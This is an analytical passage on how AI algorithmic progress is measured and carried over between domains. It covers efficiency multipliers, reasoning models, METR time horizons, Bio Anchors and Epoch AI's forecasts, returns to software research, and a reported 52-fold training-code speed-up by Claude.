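Changes made after pre-training provide more direct evidence, because researchers can test the same model with and without them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates efficiency multipliers for a range of such changes. For example, Toolformer, a language model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests is more than 20-fold.

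Most of the changes were worth more than 5 times the compute on at least one benchmark, and some were worth more than 20 times. But the gains were very uneven:

| Change | Large gains | Small gains or none |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20-fold on facts, maths and dates | None in translation |
| Looking up similar text in a database | 43-fold in predicting Wikipedia text | Almost none on two other tests |
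| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26-fold on SuperGLUE | About 2-fold on two other tests |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 67-fold on a letter puzzle | Under 9-fold on several maths and common-sense tests |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | Over 67-fold in maths | About 5-fold in science and engineering |
| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | Over 3,900-fold in following instructions | None on many language tests |

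Davidson and colleagues warn that a change that produces a 5-fold gain on one benchmark isn't necessarily as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with a wider range of tasks.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied only on published results, so many of their gains are lower bounds. They found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in more recent models. Some changes also greatly increase the compute needed for each answer. For instance, generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one takes about 200 times as much compute as answering once.

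Some abilities have no multiplier to calculate. A language model on its own can't carry out a chemistry experiment however much compute went into it, but Davidson and colleagues describe a system that did so using GPT-4 and laboratory equipment. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also counts the ability to handle images as important progress that can't be measured as an efficiency gain.

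### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more compute would give the same improvement, starting with OpenAI's o1 and its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. It fits a curve relating the compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, this is about 9 times GPT-4o's compute.

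Gains are similar on two sets of competition maths problems, MATH Level 5 and Mock AIME. Across several pairs of models, the estimates range from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, but Anthropic's gained more on MATH.

Scores on most other benchmarks improved too, usually by more than 5 percentage points. About 10 percent of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models had little or no advantage on GeoBench or in creative writing. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning helps most where a program can check the answer, because this gives developers a clear training signal. That can't be the whole explanation, because several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, even though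 GPT-4.5 probably had more training compute and was known for its writing.

Epoch AI attributes about half of the tenfold gain to training and half to extended thinking, which makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much text per answer. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold gain is about threefold, so a count of effective training compute should include only the threefold gain from training.

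Every model that raised the frontier of the Rosetta Stone index after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and the team thinks the spread of these models explains why capability then grew faster than the earlier trend implied. The team says its benchmarks are probably biased towards maths and reasoning, where these models improved most. The index would probably have risen less if it had included more tests like GeoBench.

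### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in human working time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR first measured this for software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the comparison with published results from other benchmarks:

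| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its visual interface | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured by time between failures | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful figure | Not measured |

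The gap in computer use may partly reflect poor tools rather than weak reasoning. The creators of the OSWorld benchmark traced 75 percent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reports that the best systems at the time completed a little over 40 percent of OSWorld tasks, which take people about two minutes each. It contrasts this with AI systems' ability to quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

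A time horizon isn't a useful measure for video, because a video's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. A longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps of reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would fall to 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

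These estimates are rough because METR often had only a model's overall score and had to assume how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes time horizons as growing similarly across domains but differing greatly in length. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

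Similar growth in time horizons doesn't imply similar efficiency multipliers. Better algorithms can lengthen a horizon, but so can more training compute, longer thinking or better tools. The relationship between horizons and compute may also differ between domains. Suppose a horizon grows in proportion to effective compute in one domain and to its square root in another. If both horizons become 8 times as long, effective compute has grown 8-fold in the first domain and 64-fold in the second.

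*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides two fits that let us estimate how time horizon grows with compute on software tasks. In the first, a model's time horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69 × capability). In the second, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. Multiplying 3.69 by 0.168 gives an exponent of 0.62, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about four times as long. There is no comparable figure for computer use or driving, so we can't convert trends in time horizons in those domains into effective compute.

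### General ability or broad training?

There is good evidence that general capability is more than an artefact of the benchmarks. When the Rosetta Stone team dropped random sets of benchmarks, the estimated yearly rise in capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 percent of trials. The team's index also predicts METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks. Their published forecasts also held up for models released later, such as Llama 3.1.

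But most of these checks use the kinds of test that developers already care about. The Rosetta Stone team tried to measure the effect by comparing estimated capability on nine recent benchmarks for which at least one major lab had reported results and on ten for which none had. It was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant, but with a k of 0.168 it is equivalent to doubling the training compute. The comparison also can't detect a bias that both groups share, and a benchmark that labs don't report may still resemble the tasks they train on.

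METR gives reasons to expect such a bias. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. People may also tend to create benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but the benchmarks METR examined test very little of what those jobs require.

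Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, separate abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only in the deep world would a multiplier measured on benchmarks apply to tasks that nobody has trained for.

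Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's hard work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, although models could still generalise well from such data. A general multiplier is a reasonable rough guide for text-based tasks with checkable answers, though it may be wrong by a factor of several on any one task. We have much less reason to trust it for nursing or management.

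Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that they weren't trained on, and checking whether the results still track general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers included in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

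## How forecasts carry a gain from one domain to AI in general

Many forecasters want to know when AI will become transformative, meaning that its wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has trained such a system, so nobody can measure how quickly the compute needed to train one is falling. Forecasters have to use a rate measured in images, language or some other field and decide how much of it applies to transformative AI.

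### Cotra's discount

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, was an influential forecast of this kind. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, partly by comparison with the human brain. She also estimated how quickly effective compute would grow towards that amount. Her median date for transformative AI was 2053.

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for ImageNet. She also had a colleague's summary of Grace's 2013 survey, which suggested 13 to 36 months. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her reasons for assuming slower progress than this:

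- Both sources cover narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly.
- No one can work directly on the cost of training a transformative model before one exists. That cost can fall only if improvements to image classifiers or language models happen to carry over.
- A transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

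The last reason can justify a large discount. If those three problems each took a third of the compute and only vision became 25 times as efficient, total compute would fall by a factor of just 1.5.

Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the discount, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. According to Alexander, she settled on growth of about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the doubling time is about 32 months, twice the ImageNet figure, so she in effect assumed a portability of 0.5 from ImageNet to transformative AI.

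Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds also defines effective compute as software efficiency times physical compute. He added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. But he kept a low rate of algorithmic progress, and the February 2026 Epoch AI essay says he used an argument similar to Cotra's about progress measured on benchmarks.

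### The verdict on Bio Anchors

Alexander concludes that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right and was wrong mainly about algorithmic progress. He uses John Crox's 2025 comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data and projections. In the table, the 2.8 follows from the other figures in its column, and the last row shows how long effective compute would take to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the increase that Alexander says the forecast had to cover.

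| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures | Only algorithms corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Physical compute per year | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Effective compute per year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 8.3-fold |
| Years to grow 10¹²-fold | 22 | 12 | 13 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress removes nine of the ten years of difference. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030, a bigger change than Davidson got by adding AI-driven research.

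Alexander's explanation of the error is less convincing. He says matching AlexNet was an easy task, and that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks. But most of that tenfold range comes from one extreme target. For ordinary targets, the measured rate depends more on the choice of method than on the difficulty of the task.

The comparison also can't show whether Cotra was right to apply a discount. The 3-fold rate comes from text prediction, which, like ImageNet, is a narrow problem with a clear measure that many researchers work on directly, so her objection to ImageNet applies here too. The comparison does show that 1.3-fold a year was much too low for language models. If transformative AI grows out of language models, as now seems likely, that is strong evidence that her number was too low, but it doesn't show what the right discount would have been.

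Alexander also cites Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who criticised Cotra for using single values for uncertain quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. This made the forecast too confident. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

### Epoch AI's domain transfer multiplier

In 2023, Epoch AI published a forecasting model that gives the gap between domains its own parameter. The model starts with the rate of progress in image classification and multiplies it by a "domain transfer multiplier", which represents how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI might be:

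growth for transformative AI = growth in image classification × domain transfer multiplier

Growth is measured in orders of magnitude per year, so the multiplier sets how much of each year's gain in image classification carries over to transformative AI. Epoch AI polled its staff to choose the multiplier's values. The resulting distribution is lognormal with a median of about 0.66, and it gives a 20 percent chance that the multiplier is above 1, meaning that progress towards transformative AI is faster than in image classification.

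The technical appendix puts growth in image classification at 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.5-fold. The multiplier then makes an enormous difference:

| Domain transfer multiplier | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (10th percentile) | 1.6-fold | 90-fold |
| 0.66 (median) | 2.3-fold | 4,500-fold |
| 1 (no adjustment) | 3.5-fold | 320,000-fold |
| 1.24 (90th percentile) | 4.8-fold | 6.6 million-fold |

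Applying the median of 0.66 to the growth rate lowers the ten-year gain by a factor of about 70. Mistakenly applying it to the final gain would lower that gain by a factor of only 1.5.

Epoch AI also puts an uncertain limit on total algorithmic progress, with a median of about 160,000-fold. Growth slows as the gain approaches this limit, which affects the faster rates most. At the median limit, the 70-fold difference shrinks to about 31-fold.

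The main text gives a starting rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which matches Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month doubling time, but the appendix gives 0.55. The appendix is probably out of date, because its 80 percent interval of 0.35 to 0.75 is the same as the one from an earlier staff poll that Epoch AI said it had replaced in July 2023. At a rate of 0.4, the median multiplier reduces growth from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold a year, which makes a 22-fold difference after ten years, before any limit is applied.

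A separate parameter is an improvement on Cotra's approach because readers can see the discount and change it. But a poll can't supply evidence that the people answering it don't have. If we take language models as a stand-in for transformative AI, a 3-fold gain a year implies a multiplier of about 1.2, and the Epoch AI essay's guess of 10-fold a year implies 2.5. The poll's distribution gives only about an 11 percent chance to values above 1.2, and about one chance in 300 to values above 2.5. (The 10-fold guess includes post-training, for which the image figure has no real equivalent.)

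Instead of applying a discount, a forecast can start with the domain that most resembles its target. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects doubling times for images, translation, games, language models and algorithms in general. Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models, because these are the most likely basis for AI that can do AI research and because the language study uses the most data. They choose a doubling time of six months, which lies between eight months for training and about four months for the cost of running a model. This estimate doesn't depend on applying gains from images to other domains, but it still assumes that text prediction and prices are good guides to research ability. Eth and Davidson point out that the price trend also includes cheaper hardware and lower profit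 margins.

### Returns to software research

Forecasts in which AI automates its own research require estimates of how fast efficiency has been growing and how much progress each unit of research effort produces. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If doubling cumulative effort makes algorithms four times as efficient, r is 2.

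Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A⁻ᵝ × Eᵏ

A is efficiency, E is current research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and k measures how much research speeds up when effort increases. The returns, r, equal k/β.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(k − β). It rises over time if k is greater than β, meaning r is greater than 1. Researchers call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

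The time each doubling takes follows from the definition. Each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the AI workforce only doubles. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to Epoch AI's central estimates, four of them as Forethought reports them, as if AI research had the same returns as each field:

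| Field | Kind of efficiency | r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computation while playing | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Linear programming | Solving time | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image classification | Training compute | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | Steps of experience | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| SAT solvers | Solving time | 3.5 | 0.61 |

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. After a first doubling that took 30 days, the fifth would take about 4 days if AI research resembled work on SAT solvers, and about 53 days if it resembled work on chess.

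Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data is the best. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much each update improves its rating. Epoch AI converted those improvements into equivalent computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. The estimate's standard error is 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1.

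For each of the other four fields, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. None of those estimates is significantly above 1. For image classification, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

The threshold of 1 doesn't apply directly to every row, either. Needing less compute for training doesn't by itself let a lab run more copies of an AI researcher, although the lab could use the saved compute to train a more capable one. A reduction in the experience a game-playing program needs is even further from what the equation describes.

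### From five fields to one forecast

Forethought treats these estimates as evidence about AI research in general, with image classification as the most relevant of the five. Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upward twice, each time by perhaps as much as twofold. One adjustment is for improvements that add to better training, such as post-training and ways of running models faster. The other is for new capabilities that efficiency measurements miss. This gives an r of about 1 to 4, which they reduce to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers could no longer run ever more and larger experiments if the amount of hardware stopped growing.

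These adjustments matter more than most of the differences between fields. Doubling even the chess estimate twice would raise it from 0.8 to 3.2. Eth and Davidson give reasons for each adjustment, but the sizes are their judgements, and their final range extends from below the threshold to above it.

Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) adds little independent support because, as it acknowledges, it and the Forethought report both draw heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates.

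Research effort is also hard to assign to a single field. Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) estimates returns for vision, reinforcement learning and language by counting papers in each. But language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision, so some of the effort behind progress in language appears in the vision count. Adding all vision papers to the language count would overstate that effort, because most have nothing to do with language. An estimate for one field therefore means less on its own when gains carry over easily between fields.

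### When returns differ between fields

A high r in one field speeds up AI research only if gains in that field make AI systems better or cheaper researchers. A faster SAT solver mostly doesn't. The equation can allow for this. If a fraction p of each gain carries over to research ability, on a logarithmic scale, then research effort is proportional to Aᵖ and the condition for acceleration becomes

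p × r > 1

If p is 0.66, the median of Epoch AI's poll, r has to be above 1.5. The image-classification estimate of 1.4 meets the original threshold but not this one. The poll was about a different question, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a modest loss between fields can reverse the conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens if AI helps to improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on. Suppose training consists of two processes whose compute costs add up:

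1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves the second process quickly but doesn't help with the first. At first, a better A₂ raises overall efficiency, which makes the AI better at research and speeds up the next improvement. As the second process needs less compute, the first takes up nearly all of the total, and further gains in A₂ add little to overall efficiency. If both processes start out using the same amount of compute, a 100-fold gain in A₂ makes training 1.98 times as efficient, and an infinite gain would make it only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A forecaster who measured returns during the spurt, or only in the second process, could mistake it for the start of an explosion.

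They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities can accelerate without any progress in the broad ones. The acceleration might be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and parts of mathematics, while progress elsewhere depends on data that is slow to collect. In that case, effective compute measured on algorithm-design tasks could grow explosively and still be a poor guide to AI in general.

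### Faster progress and scale dependence

Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI points out that two recent findings push estimates of r in opposite directions. Most estimates for language models assume that efficiency grows 3-fold a year. If the true rate is 10-fold, as Ho guesses, the same research produced more progress and r should be higher. When progress is steady, r is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort:

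r = growth of efficiency / growth of effort

Ho says the correction should raise r "several-fold". The formula gives a smaller increase of about 2.1-fold, because growth rates are logarithmic (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1). Ho adds that progress may have been slower before the recent rise of post-training, which would make the correction for earlier years even smaller.

The second finding is that some of the most important gains depend on scale, so part of the measured progress comes from buying more compute, while the usual models treat it all as the result of research. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the MIT results as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If the industry's training runs had stayed small, r would then be only 0.44 times as high (ln 1.5 / ln 2.5). That would roughly cancel the correction for faster progress, although the two adjustments come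 from different studies and we shouldn't expect them to match so closely.

Ho finds a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before looking into the question, but he still gives about a 15 percent chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. He is uncertain partly because better data may not depend on scale in the same way, so AI systems that build good training tasks might avoid the bottleneck.

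Compute for experiments is a separate constraint from the size of the final training run. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input and human work for one-third. If automation increases only the work and not the compute, effective returns fall by a factor of three. All their estimates for the three fields then fall below 1. Even doubling r to allow for 10-fold progress would not raise the image-classification estimate above 1. The factor of three depends on a particular assumption about how easily researchers can replace experiments with thinking, and there is little evidence to test it.

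In a rough calculation that combines several of these quantities, Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude in 2026, after a rise of 16 points on the index. That is about 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI has not reached the threshold.

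That conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year and research effort still tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, below the 9 percent they calculate. But faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again, and effort has probably grown faster recently. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation also treats a point on the index as equally useful for all research and ignores scale dependence.

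### A 52-fold speed-up in training code

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the speed-up its Claude models achieved on a piece of AI training code had risen from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. The task is close to real AI research, and the increase supports the claim that Claude has become much better at making code run faster when a program can measure the result.

It doesn't follow that AI training in general has become 52 times as efficient, or even 17 times, the ratio of the two figures. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and engineers at AI companies have already made many of the easy improvements to the code for their largest models. Code can also run faster without performing fewer operations.

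A 52-fold gain in one part of training would also produce a smaller gain in training as a whole. If the part that Claude can improve accounts for half of the training cost, speeding it up 3-fold makes the whole process 1.5 times as efficient, and speeding it up 52-fold makes the whole process only 1.96 times as efficient.

Other results suggest that Claude's research abilities are improving unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but still solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, and Claude's success rate rose only from 50 percent for models released in 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. That rise isn't directly comparable with the 17-fold rise in the code result, because a success rate of 50 percent can at most double.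 Still, the code result clearly doesn't measure research ability as a whole.

Some evidence also suggests that gains of this kind run out quickly. METR tested AI agents on NanoGPT, a small language model whose training code people compete to speed up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement by human contributors cost about $2,500. To use the 52-fold figure in a forecast of effective compute, Anthropic would need to show how much Claude's changes reduce the compute that its own largest training runs need to reach the same capability.
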